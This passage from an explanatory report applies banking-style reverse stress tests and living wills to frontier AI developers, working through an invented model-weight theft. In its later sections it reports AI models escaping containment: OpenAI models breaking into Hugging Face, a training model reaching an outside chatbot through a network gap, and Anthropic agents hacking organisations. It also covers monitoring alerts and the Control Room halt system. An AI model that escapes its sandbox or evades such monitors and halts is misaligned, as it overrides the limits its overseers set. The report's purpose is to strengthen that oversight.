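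They have not yet tried the procedure, and they say that trying it is the best way to find out whether it has any value. A small trial would be fairly easy. Two groups of underwriters could price the same story without consulting each other. If one group put the yearly chance at 1% and the other at 0.001%, the combined estimate would be of little use to a developer, though both groups might still agree on what the attack would cost.

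### What bank tests suggest about bad results

In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Judge examines how bank stress tests developed. Her study is one of eight on other fields that informed a 2025 Microsoft white paper of the same name. She explains that the first US test, in early 2009, was credible partly because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to rescue any bank that failed the test and could not raise enough capital itself. Without such funds, supervisors are reluctant to reveal a weakness because the news could start a panic.

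A regulator of AI could face the same problem. Suppose a test finds that thieves could copy a widely used model within an hour. Publishing the result would alert the thieves, and a regulator without the power to order a repair might prefer a milder test that finds nothing. Deciding in advance who must act on a bad result, and how quickly, would help. AI differs from banking, though, because a developer has to fix the weakness before anyone exploits it, whereas new capital can repair a bank even after a large loss.

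Judge adds that banks also run their own stress tests, which give a separate view of how well they manage risk. A regulator could learn from an AI developer's test in the same way, even if it did not trust the result. For instance, a test that considered only last year's dangers would reveal a weak process for managing risk.

Who runs the test may matter too. *What we can learn from stress testing for AI regulation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that central banks have run stress tests much more successfully than other bodies in both the United States and the European Union. It says a US regulator of AI should therefore ideally resemble the Federal Reserve, but that this is unlikely.

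Financial supervisors have also begun to discuss testing banks against AI. QA Financial's *Standard Chartered legal head flags urgent push for AI stress testing* reports on an inquiry by British MPs, who worried that many firms might use similar models that would reinforce one another's reactions in a crisis. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told them that AI-specific stress tests could be "extremely valuable" and suggested adding AI-driven scenarios to future market-wide tests. Such a test could show whether banks would survive a shock caused by AI, but not whether an AI developer could have prevented it.

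### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks (roughly, risks of large-scale harm to society). As Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework document describing how they manage these risks.

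The code asks signatories to write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. Every signatory must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. Each developer decides how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed to make them. It then uses them to model how the harm could come about, and estimates the harm's probability and severity, which it may present as a risk matrix.

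The code therefore combines scenarios with likelihood scoring. Developers could write their scenarios by assuming a catastrophe and searching for its causes, though the code doesn't require this. For example, they could start from "loss of control", which is already an outcome. They could also write only one convenient scenario for each risk, unless the AI Office objected that this was too few.

California's SB 53 imposes no similar duty. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards they apply and how they manage risks from using models internally. They can do this without writing any scenarios. New York's RAISE Act closely follows the Californian law.

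A Californian developer can, however, be fined for breaking the commitments in its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is still unclear. The rule could also discourage ambitious promises, because a developer that skipped a yearly reverse stress test could be fined only if it had promised one.

### What developers have published

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 100% means a framework meets the highest possible standard. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

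Most frameworks explained little about how a catastrophe could happen. On risk modelling, which covers such explanations, Meta scored 41% and xAI 31%, while the other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. xAI's framework divided the development of a biological or chemical weapon with AI into five steps so that the company could identify the critical ones.

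Developers with good scenarios did not always have good safeguards. The table compares some developers' scores for risk identification with their scores for risk treatment, which covers safeguards and monitoring.

| Developer | Identifying risks | Treating risks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% | 38% |
| Anthropic | 26% | 41% |
| Meta | 23% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 5% |
| Amazon | 11% | 23% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 28% |
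| Median of all twelve | 16% | 21% |

xAI published the most detailed pathway but had the lowest score for treating risks, and scored zero for describing how it protects its models from theft. Amazon did the opposite. It described its security in nearly three pages of detail but said much less about which catastrophes that security should prevent. A bank's reverse stress test is supposed to connect the two, because the bank must decide what to change after finding a plausible route to failure.

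None of the twelve companies published probability or severity scores for its risk models. Cohere rated the likelihood and severity of various harms, and NVIDIA multiplied likelihood, severity and "observability", but neither connected these ratings to scenarios. Meta and xAI published scenarios without ratings. The frameworks therefore don't allow a direct comparison of ratings and scenarios for the same danger.

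All twelve frameworks also scored 10% or less for finding kinds of risk that nobody had identified before. Carpenter and colleagues want their story writers to fill this gap. Developers carry out red-teaming, which might reveal such risks, but every framework scored 10% or less for using the findings to improve risk models.

These scores measure what developers publish, and a developer may do more or less than that. xAI, for example, had promised to share evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without the usual report. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, one of the twelve developers. Their scores are also partly out of date, because they cover an Anthropic policy from May 2025 that the company replaced in February 2026.

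### How close Meta came to a reverse stress test

Meta's framework, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, began with a list of catastrophic outcomes. For each one, Meta developed threat scenarios and mapped the pathways that could cause it. In one scenario, a model carries out an entire attack on a company's well-protected network without human help, much faster or more cheaply than criminals otherwise could. Meta then listed an ability the model would need, such as solving complex hacking exercises as well as a professional.

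| Part of a reverse stress test | Meta's framework |
|---|---|
| Fix the failure endpoint | Lists catastrophic outcomes, including widespread economic damage from fraud |
| Explain what could cause it | Describes threat scenarios and causal pathways |
| Include failures of the organisation's own defences | The hacking example covers the model's abilities but no failed safeguards |
| Count harm to which others contributed | Applies the strictest response only if the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario |
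| Decide what to change | Commits to stopping development if safeguards prove inadequate |

Meta therefore completed much of the first half of a reverse stress test. Its hacking scenario helps staff decide which abilities to test for. But if the attack had already happened, investigators would also want to know how the attackers got access to the model, why nobody noticed them and what staff could have done in time, and a list of abilities doesn't cover any of this. The word "uniquely" is also a weakness, because Meta could dismiss an attack that its model helped with if a rival's model would have worked equally well.

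*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar weakness in the capability thresholds most developers rely on. Some developers link these thresholds to general harm scenarios, but often neglect outside conditions such as the number and skill of attackers. If criminals become more skilled at using AI, the danger can grow even if the model doesn't change. Ten of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 10% or less for monitoring such changes.

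A scenario that includes attackers and safeguards is harder to write, because developers have little evidence about either. Ziosi and colleagues list identifying unprecedented events as an unsolved problem. Databases of past AI incidents help only a little, since many rely on voluntary reports and may favour publicised incidents over the most serious ones. Many safeguards are also so new that nobody knows how well they work outside tests. A developer may therefore be unable to estimate how often its monitoring would miss an attacker, but it can still assume that the monitoring has failed, as European nuclear regulators did with the power supply, and find out what else would stop the attacker.

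## A reverse stress test of an AI developer, worked through

In this example, thieves have copied a developer's most capable model and the developer cannot get it back. The failure endpoint is the moment the copy is complete. The company and figures are invented, and the example covers organisation and decisions rather than theft techniques.

The thieves could then misuse the model on a large scale without any of the developer's safeguards, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft. In October 2026, attackers gained access to some customers' datasets and to incomplete model weights at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, according to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*. Incomplete weights are not a working copy of a frontier model, but the incident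 makes the endpoint easier to take seriously.

### From the stolen model back to the first decision

The invented developer had three safeguards. Two people had to approve any access to the weights, a limit restricted how much data could leave the computers that held them, and a monitoring system alerted staff to unusual activity. The thieves succeeded, so all three must have failed at the same time. Three separate pieces of bad luck could explain this, but the analysts think a shared cause is more plausible. They find three conditions that could have weakened several safeguards together:

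- **An exception granted under deadline.** Engineers were late preparing a launch, so an executive let one group of computers work without the second approval or the transfer limit. Alerts from these computers went to a queue that staff read once a day. The exception was supposed to last two weeks.
- **An overworked team.** The same five people reviewed exceptions, set the transfer limits and read the alerts. Nobody found time to end the exception.
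- **A shared supplier.** One outside company hosted the exempted computers and also ran the system that staff used to log in. A breach at that company could therefore affect every safeguard.

The analysts then work backwards from the theft. At each point, they write down what somebody could have seen and which decisions were still open.

| Time before the copy was complete | What happened | Visible sign | Decision still open |
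|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Copying began | An unread alert in the daily queue | Cut the connection |
| 3 days | The supplier told its customers about a breach | The supplier's notice | Disconnect the exempted computers until somebody had checked them |
| 6 weeks | The exception passed its end date | An overdue entry in the list of exceptions | End the exception |
| 8 weeks | The executive granted the exception | One request that weakened all three safeguards | Refuse it, or delay the launch |
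| 6 months | The number of alerts doubled | A growing backlog | Hire more staff, or give fewer people access to the model |
| 1 year | The developer gave both jobs to one supplier | The contract | Use a second supplier for one of them |

The early signs are easy to overrate in hindsight. A large company signs many contracts, and few of them lead to a theft. The request for an exception is a better place to act, because anyone reading it could have seen that it weakened all three safeguards at once. Two hours before the end, the outcome depended on one engineer seeing the alert and being willing to interrupt an important launch.

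A visible sign also helps only if someone is required to act on it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had seen models reaching the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

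The supplier's notice may come too late as well. On 24 October, attackers used a breach at a cloud provider to reach Fireworks' development machines. Notion, a software company and Fireworks customer, first heard of an incident on 2 November and learned four days later that its own customers' data might be affected (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). With a similar delay, the invented developer would probably have received the notice after the theft.

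### One in a million or one in a thousand

Suppose each of the three safeguards fails once in 100 attempts. If they fail independently, all three fail together in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of attempts, or one in a million. But suppose that a single condition, present in 1 attempt in 1,000, disables all three. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) discusses this problem for two safeguards, and the calculation for three is similar:

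joint failure = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂ × q₃

Here c is the chance that the shared condition is present, and each q is the chance that one safeguard fails when that condition is absent. The result is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001, or about 1 in 1,000. The safeguards are a thousand times more likely to fail together than in the first calculation, and almost all of that risk comes from the shared condition.

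This changes which improvements are worth paying for:

| Change | Joint failures per million attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 1,001 |
| Make each safeguard ten times more reliable | 1,000 |
| Add a fourth safeguard that the condition also disables | 1,000 |
| Make the condition ten times rarer | 101 |
| Add a fourth safeguard that the condition does not affect | 10 |

The fourth safeguard in the last row helps because it works when the others fail, even though it fails as often as they do, once in 100 attempts.

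If attempts come at random times, a condition present in 1 attempt in 1,000 exists for about nine hours a year. The exception in the invented case lasted eight weeks, or 15% of the year, and ending it on time would have reduced that to 4%. An attacker who knew about the exception would not choose a random time, so it could be present in far more than 15% of attempts.

Aircraft engineers have met the same problem. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes lithium-ion batteries whose manufacturer expected them to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system for removing smoke, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system.

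*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares one alignment technique that fails 1% of the time with a set of techniques that each fail 10% of the time. Ten such techniques look very safe if their failures are independent, because all ten would fail together only once in 10 billion cases. But if a shared cause makes every technique fail in 1 case in 1,000, ten techniques are hardly better than four.

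Developers who use AI models to check other AI models may struggle to find an independent safeguard. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which five coding agents, using 23 models, wrote 48 versions of the same program, many of which failed in the same places. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. A second model that reads the alerts may therefore miss what the first one missed, even if a different company trained it.

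### The same theft on a grid

Likelihood scoring would reduce this whole case to one entry. On the three-by-three grid used earlier, the theft belongs in the catastrophic column if the staff assume the worst about the thieves. The row depends on what they believe about the safeguards. With 20 serious attempts a year, the possible scores are:

| What the scorer assumes | Chance of a theft in a year | Score |
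|---|---|---|
| The safeguards fail independently | 0.002% | 3 |
| A shared condition disables them in 1 attempt in 1,000 | 2% | 6 |
| An exception disables them for eight weeks of the year | 96% | 9 |

The last figure assumes that every attempt during those eight weeks succeeds, so it is an upper estimate. But nobody could reach a score of 9 without already knowing about the exception, and filling in a grid doesn't require anyone to look for it. A score set in January would also stay at 3 when the executive granted the exception in March. Unlike the reverse stress test, the grid does let the board compare theft with the company's other risks.

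### Fault trees

Engineers have long used fault tree analysis to work back from a disaster to its possible causes. They put the failure they want to explain, called the top event, at the top of a diagram and draw its possible causes beneath it. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of the method, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

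For the invented theft, the top event is that an attempt gets past all the safeguards. Beneath it is an OR gate whose two branches are the exception and an AND gate joining three separate failures. Engineers then look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the top event. Here, these are the exception alone and the three failures together. The developer should start with the exception, since it can produce the top event by itself.

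The fault tree helps only if the analysts draw the exception as one event. If they draw "approval waived", "limit lifted" and "alert unread" as three unrelated events, the calculated probability is again one in a million. The result also depends heavily on the failure rates analysts supply for the basic events, as *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) notes, and an AI developer has few such rates.

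*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) used fault trees to map how an AI far more intelligent than people could seize control from them. It based the trees on published arguments and suggested that the diagrams could guide action even without probabilities. But a tree built from the literature can contain only routes that somebody has already described. Jackson and colleagues see a related difficulty in applying classical risk assessment to AI. Classical assessment assumes that engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, and general-purpose models operate in too many settings for that.

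### System-theoretic process analysis

Accidents can also happen when every part works as its designers intended. As the Mars Polar Lander descended in 1999, its legs unfolded and its sensors gave a false signal, as engineers knew they would. The software took the signal for a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. Leveson and Thomas use this case to argue for system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a matter of keeping a system under control. It has four steps, applied here to the invented theft:

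1. Choose the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss. Here, the hazard is that the model sits on computers with too little protection.
2. Draw who controls what, and what information they receive. The engineer on duty can cut the connection, but learns of trouble only from the alerts.
3. Look for ways each action could be unsafe. The engineer might not cut the connection, might cut it when nothing is wrong, might cut it too late, or might restore it too soon.
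4. Explain how each unsafe action could come about. The engineer would act too late if the alert waited in a daily queue.

Apart from the overdue exception, nearly everything in the invented case worked as designed. The executive had the authority to grant the exception, the monitoring system sent its alert, and staff read the queue on schedule. A search for broken parts could therefore easily miss this scenario.

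Leveson and Thomas write that in many comparisons STPA found every scenario that older methods found, and more. They promote the method, so independent comparisons would be stronger evidence.

The fullest published application to a frontier developer is by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They used company documents, laws and published research to model a typical developer whose staff use an AI agent to write code. Their STPA began with six losses and eight hazards, and produced about 250 scenarios, grouped into roughly 30 types. In one, staff correctly decide to shut down the agent, but the company's approval procedure takes so long that the harm happens first.

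They also used two related methods. They compared what developers had published and found that the documents named an official who could expand a model's use before a full audit, but nobody responsible for pausing or restricting it. Such a person may exist inside the companies, but outsiders can't check. They also found that one policy function sets the rules for the engineers, the agent, the code reviewers and the monitoring system. If it gradually relaxes those rules under pressure to work faster, all four weaken together. This is a common cause, like the exception in the invented case, but it is slower and harder to notice.

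Carlucci and colleagues had no data from inside a company, so they could not establish how often any of this happens, and they deliberately did not rank the scenarios. One AI model generated the first list of scenarios and another sorted them, which may have affected what they considered. They dropped one possible way for information to leak because it seemed unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. In a reverse stress test, analysts assume the theft has already happened, so they would instead have to identify which of those safeguards was missing.

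### How a reviewer would recognise a formality

A developer could fill in the same headings without learning anything. A reviewer can tell the difference by how specific the entries are:

| Entry in a formality | Entry in a real exercise |
|---|---|
| "A sophisticated attacker defeats our safeguards" | The exception, its end date and the executive who granted it |
| "We will strengthen monitoring" | "From 1 March, the engineer on duty can cut the connection without asking anyone" |
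| "Our policy requires two approvals" | The number of computers now exempt from that policy |
| "We will review our suppliers" | The safeguard that will move to another supplier, with a date and a budget |

The reviewer should then check the entries against actual practice, for example by phoning the engineer on duty at night and asking whose permission they would need to cut the connection. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that auditors see the number and age of open exceptions and the time between an alert and a response. They suggest giving auditors the full data in confidence and publishing only a summary, because these figures could help an attacker.

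The reviewer should also look for thefts that the exercise left out. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a single compromised employee could steal years of research within minutes. That would eliminate the two hours in the invented case, and faster monitoring might not help. The decisive choice would be how many people to give access. A well-funded government might not need an exception. The safeguards that Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed from public documents were not designed to stop state attackers or sophisticated insiders.

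Closing the exception would protect the developer from the theft it imagined, but the exercise cannot show whether one of these others is more likely. It also cannot show what the thieves would do with the model or whether the developer would notice the theft.

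## Planning from assumed failure: recovery plans and living wills

Once thieves have copied a model, the developer has to decide what to do, probably with little time and poor information. Regulators require large banks to have two plans ready for the equivalent moment. In a recovery plan, a bank explains how it would survive severe stress. In a resolution plan, often called a living will, the bank or a public authority assumes that recovery has failed and explains how to sell, restructure or close the bank while payments and other critical services continue.

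### What a recovery plan contains

A recovery plan sets out indicators for staff to watch, trigger levels at which managers must meet and decide, the options open to them, and who makes the decision. The invented bank from the earlier sections might use two indicators:

| Indicator | Early warning | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| CET1 ratio | 9.5% | 8% |
| Share of funding withdrawn in one day | 2% | 5% |

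In the recession scenario, the bank's ratio falls to 7.7% in the third quarter and sets off the first trigger a year before the low point. In the run on the bank after its office loans go bad, the ratio never falls below 8.5%, so the first trigger isn't set off. But creditors try to withdraw $70 billion in four days, about 9% of the bank's funding each day, which sets off the second trigger on the first day.

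The options also have to suit the crisis:

| Option | Time needed | In the recession | In the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop paying dividends | None | Preserves capital | Saves too little cash |
| Sell a group of mortgages | Four months | Helps if the price is good | Too late |
| Borrow from the central bank against loans it has already checked | One day | Provides cash but no capital | Helps |

A bank that tested its plan only against the recession would think it had two good options, but neither would help in a run. European Union rules therefore require at least three scenarios: a crisis across the financial system, one confined to the bank, and both at once. Banks may not assume extraordinary public support in any of them. A sale will raise less if many other banks are also selling, as the ECB's 2026 exercise suggested.

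### Who writes the living will

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the largest economies, set the international standard in 2011 with its *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions*. The *Key Attributes* call for every country to have an authority that can take over a failing bank, replace its managers and transfer its business to a buyer or a temporary "bridge" bank. The authority should also be able to cancel the bank's shares and convert some of its debt into new shares, which is called a bail-in. If the invented bank had only $1 billion of capital left, converting $9 billion of bonds would raise its capital ratio from 1% to 10%. The conversion would not bring in any cash, however, so the bank could still run out if depositors withdrew their money.

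In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest banking groups to write their own living wills, showing how they could go through ordinary bankruptcy in an orderly way. In the EU, the resolution authorities write the plans, using information from the banks. The Bank of England chooses the strategy for each large British bank, which must then assess its readiness and publish a summary.

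American regulators have recently moved to reduce planning requirements. In April 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and closes failed banks, told large banks that they no longer had to describe a hypothetical failure or a strategy for a bridge bank. It asked them to focus on the information it would need to run a failed bank briefly and sell it. In October 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed to abolish its recovery planning guidelines. A bank is unlikely to predict how it will fail, but information for a buyer is useful in almost any failure. Without a scenario, though, it is harder to test whether staff could produce that information in time.

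Europe has moved the other way. Since October 2025, smaller British banks have had to plan how they would close while they can still pay everyone they owe, and a similar rule for insurers followed in June 2026. A British law passed in May 2025 lets the Bank of England use money from the banking industry to recapitalise a small failed bank before selling it. The EU has adopted recovery and resolution rules for insurers that take effect in January 2027, and its legislators agreed in June 2025 to make resolution easier to use for smaller banks.

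### The living wills that regulators rejected in 2016

In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced their decisions on the living wills of eight of the largest American banks. They jointly rejected the plans of five banks as not credible or not suited to an orderly bankruptcy: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. The FDIC alone rejected Goldman Sachs' plan, and the Federal Reserve alone rejected Morgan Stanley's. Neither agency rejected Citigroup's plan, although they found shortcomings in it.

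The reasons were mostly practical. JPMorgan, for instance, had no adequate way to estimate how much cash each of its main subsidiaries would need in a crisis, or to make sure they would have it. A subsidiary in London can fail while its parent in New York has plenty of money, if local rules or nervous managers stop the money from moving. The regulators also criticised weak triggers for board action and corporate structures that would be hard to separate. Serious errors in Wells Fargo's plan made them doubt how well the bank had prepared.

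The five banks had until October to correct the faults, and all but Wells Fargo did so. In December the regulators barred Wells Fargo from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank companies. They lifted the restrictions in April 2017, after the bank revised its plan again.

No bank of this size has gone through the bankruptcy described in its living will, so nobody knows whether the corrected plans would work. The two agencies' disagreement over Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley also shows how much deciding whether a plan is "credible" depends on judgement. But the regulators found specific weaknesses without first estimating the chance that any bank would fail, and they could penalise a bank that did not fix them.

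### Credit Suisse and the plan that Swiss authorities set aside

Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, had a CET1 ratio of 14.1% at the end of 2022, but customers had withdrawn 138 billion Swiss francs of deposits in the last three months of that year after a series of scandals and losses. On 15 March 2023, the Swiss National Bank and FINMA, the country's financial regulator, said the bank met its capital and liquidity requirements. Four days later, the authorities arranged for UBS, a rival bank, to buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs.

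Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready for Credit Suisse. The plan would have had FINMA, the financial regulator, wipe out the shareholders and convert or write off about 73 billion francs of debt. FINMA instead wrote off about 16 billion francs of the bank's riskiest bonds as part of its merger with UBS. The government provided guarantees, and the central bank's emergency lending to Credit Suisse reached 168 billion francs.

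The authorities gave several reasons for preferring the merger. Credit Suisse's problem was a loss of confidence rather than a lack of capital, so more capital might not have stopped the withdrawals. Markets were already nervous because American banks had failed the week before, and officials feared that the first bail-in of a bank this large could cause an international crisis. The FSB's review of the 2023 failures, published that October, found that, among other obstacles, a bail-in could have run into difficulties with American securities law, and authorities needed a public source of cash large enough to support a bank after resolution. Switzerland had been preparing a law to provide such support but had not yet passed it, so the government had to introduce the support by emergency decree. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2024 that the bank's managers were mainly to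 blame for its collapse, but it criticised the government for delaying that law.

The FSB still defended the planning because it had given the Swiss authorities a workable alternative to the merger. Without an alternative, officials with only one buyer must accept whatever terms it offers. This defence is reasonable, but nobody can test it because the authorities avoided using the plan in the sort of crisis for which they had written it. Their fear of using the plan made it less useful, even if it would have worked.

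The merger also had legal risks. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that FINMA had no legal basis for writing off the 16 billion francs of bonds, and FINMA appealed.

### What Silicon Valley Bank's plan was worth

Silicon Valley Bank submitted its first resolution plan to the FDIC in December 2022. The FDIC had suspended such plans in 2018 and resumed asking for them in 2021, but only from the largest banks. The FDIC had not finished reviewing Silicon Valley Bank's plan when the bank failed three months later.

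Depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and asked for another $100 billion the next day, together about 85% of the bank's deposits. The FDIC closed the bank that morning. It tried to sell the bank over the weekend but received no acceptable offer, partly because bidders had too little time to examine the accounts. The authorities then promised to protect every depositor, including those with balances above the insurance limit, and the FDIC moved the business to a bridge bank. First Citizens agreed to buy most of the business on 26 March. The plan therefore had little visible value, but the FDIC's long experience of closing banks and its power to create a bridge bank mattered a great deal.

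The case of the bank's British subsidiary also shows the value of having powers ready. On Friday 10 March, the Bank of England announced that it intended to put the subsidiary into insolvency. Because the law already gave it resolution powers, it was able to sell the subsidiary to HSBC for £1 by Monday morning instead, and customers kept access to their money.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

For a frontier AI developer, the closest equivalent of a recovery trigger is a condition for stopping work on a model. METR lists commitments to halt development among the common elements of developers' safety policies. These commitments apply if a model gains dangerous abilities before the developer has suitable safeguards.

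OpenAI had to act on such a condition after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first paused research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then checked each type of work before letting it restart. On 7 August it concluded that another model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold while it carried out smaller ones.

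Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development for safety reasons, and that its own framework had committed it to pausing at that threshold. The trigger therefore had some effect. But OpenAI had already seen its models break into another company's systems, so the August pause does not show whether the threshold alone would have been enough to prompt it.

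Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause in training, according to Axios's *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Even if safeguards usually work, a developer needs a plan for when they fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that Anthropic has admitted its own agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

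OpenAI also introduced a stricter rule for alerts. If the monitoring system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the usual burden of proof, since uncertainty leads to a pause instead of more discussion. Reliable indicators require substantial computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring on this scale adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored models use.

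### The shutdown that failed in September

The new arrangements were tested by a real incident on 20 September. An OpenAI model in training was supposed to have no internet access, but it found a gap in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send an outside chatbot a question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. According to TechSpot, the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

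If the August rule applied to this alert, staff should have paused the run about two hours earlier. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and running them with tools, until 1 October. It said it would resume only after confirming that its repairs worked and testing them against further attacks. It would not continue training the model that had reached the chatbot, and would start a new run instead. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that engineers blocked the route in two independent layers. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 23 October the company announced it had resumed training its most advanced models with tighter security and no internet access.

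OpenAI has since described a central halt system in *Control Room*. Every research job must get permission before a model produces more output. When the monitoring system or a member of staff orders a job to stop, Control Room marks it as terminated and the computers refuse its next request. This takes up to 35 seconds because the computers briefly store recent permissions. It works even if the researcher who wrote the job did not include a way to stop it. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the computers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reports that the system already covers all research on frontier models, while OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements for withdrawing a model.

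The next table shows how much difference this could have made in September. The last two columns assume the same 15-minute wait for an alert and the full 35 seconds to stop the job.

| Time since the model's unauthorised contact | What happened | Staff use the full 30 minutes, then order a halt | The system orders the halt itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
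| Model stops | 2 hours 48 minutes | 46 minutes | 16 minutes |

Control Room shortens only the last step. Once it is working, detection and human judgement account for almost all of the delay, so reducing the 35 seconds to zero would help much less than detecting the contact five minutes sooner. Also, a design that stops everything when it fails is safe only if staff do not weaken it. If false alarms or breakdowns often interrupt expensive research, people will ask for exceptions, like the one that admitted the thieves in the earlier example.

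### Who may stop a model, and who may restart it

Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. This procedure suits deciding whether to release a model next month, but it is too slow when a model is reaching the internet now. The August rule leaves the decision in the urgent case to the teams on call. Carlucci and colleagues found that developers' public documents named nobody responsible for pausing a model, and the rule partly fills that gap.

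A sensible plan would make stopping easier than restarting. The engineer on duty should be able to halt a job alone, because a mistaken halt wastes some computing time, while the harm from a mistaken delay may be irreversible. Restarting should require evidence and the approval of somebody who is not responsible for meeting the launch date. These conditions should be set in advance, just as a bank should decide before a crisis how it would reopen. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company was still working on rules to put this into practice.

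Developers should also test their options against more than one scenario, as banks do. An escape during training is the case for which OpenAI has prepared most visibly, but it is not the only one:

| Option | A model escapes during training | Criminals misuse a released model | Thieves copy a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the training run | Helps if no copy has left | No effect | No effect |
| Withdraw the model from public use | No effect | Prevents further requests | No effect on the copy |
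| Warn governments and likely targets | Helps | Helps | Helps |

After a model is stolen, warning others is the only measure that still works, so the quality of that warning matters most. A developer could prepare by deciding whom to call, what it would tell them about the model's abilities, and which defensive tools it could share.

### If the developer itself fails

OpenAI's arrangements resemble a recovery plan. They don't cover what would happen to its models if the company went bankrupt. Planning for that would require something more like a living will.

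The first problem is who would guard the model weights if the developer went bankrupt. A bankruptcy court's main task is to recover money for creditors, and the weights of a frontier model might be the most valuable thing the company owned. The highest bidder might have poor security, and the engineers who guarded the weights could leave as soon as their pay stopped. A living will could name a temporary custodian, set security standards for any buyer, and list every copy that somebody would have to guard or destroy. The plan would also need money that creditors could not claim. If guarding the models cost $25 million a month and a sale took nine months, the developer would have to set aside $225 million while it was still financially healthy.

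The second problem is keeping the service running, because hospitals, software companies and public offices may depend on the model, just as depositors depend on a bank to make payments. Customers could switch to another developer only if it had enough computing power. If a company serving 30% of the market shut down, its competitors would have to increase their output by about 43% to replace it. The living will should therefore identify which users need service most urgently and how long they could manage without it.

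These two aims can conflict. A bridge bank keeps a failed bank's good business running, but if a model is itself dangerous, keeping it running preserves the danger. The developer could prepare for this by maintaining an older, less capable model to serve essential users while the newer one is offline. The developer would have to test in advance whether those users' software still works with the older model.

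### Emergency plans outside the company

Some governments have begun to plan for AI emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes how Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and epidemics. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued a guide for providers of generative AI that covers all four phases and sorts incidents into four severity levels.

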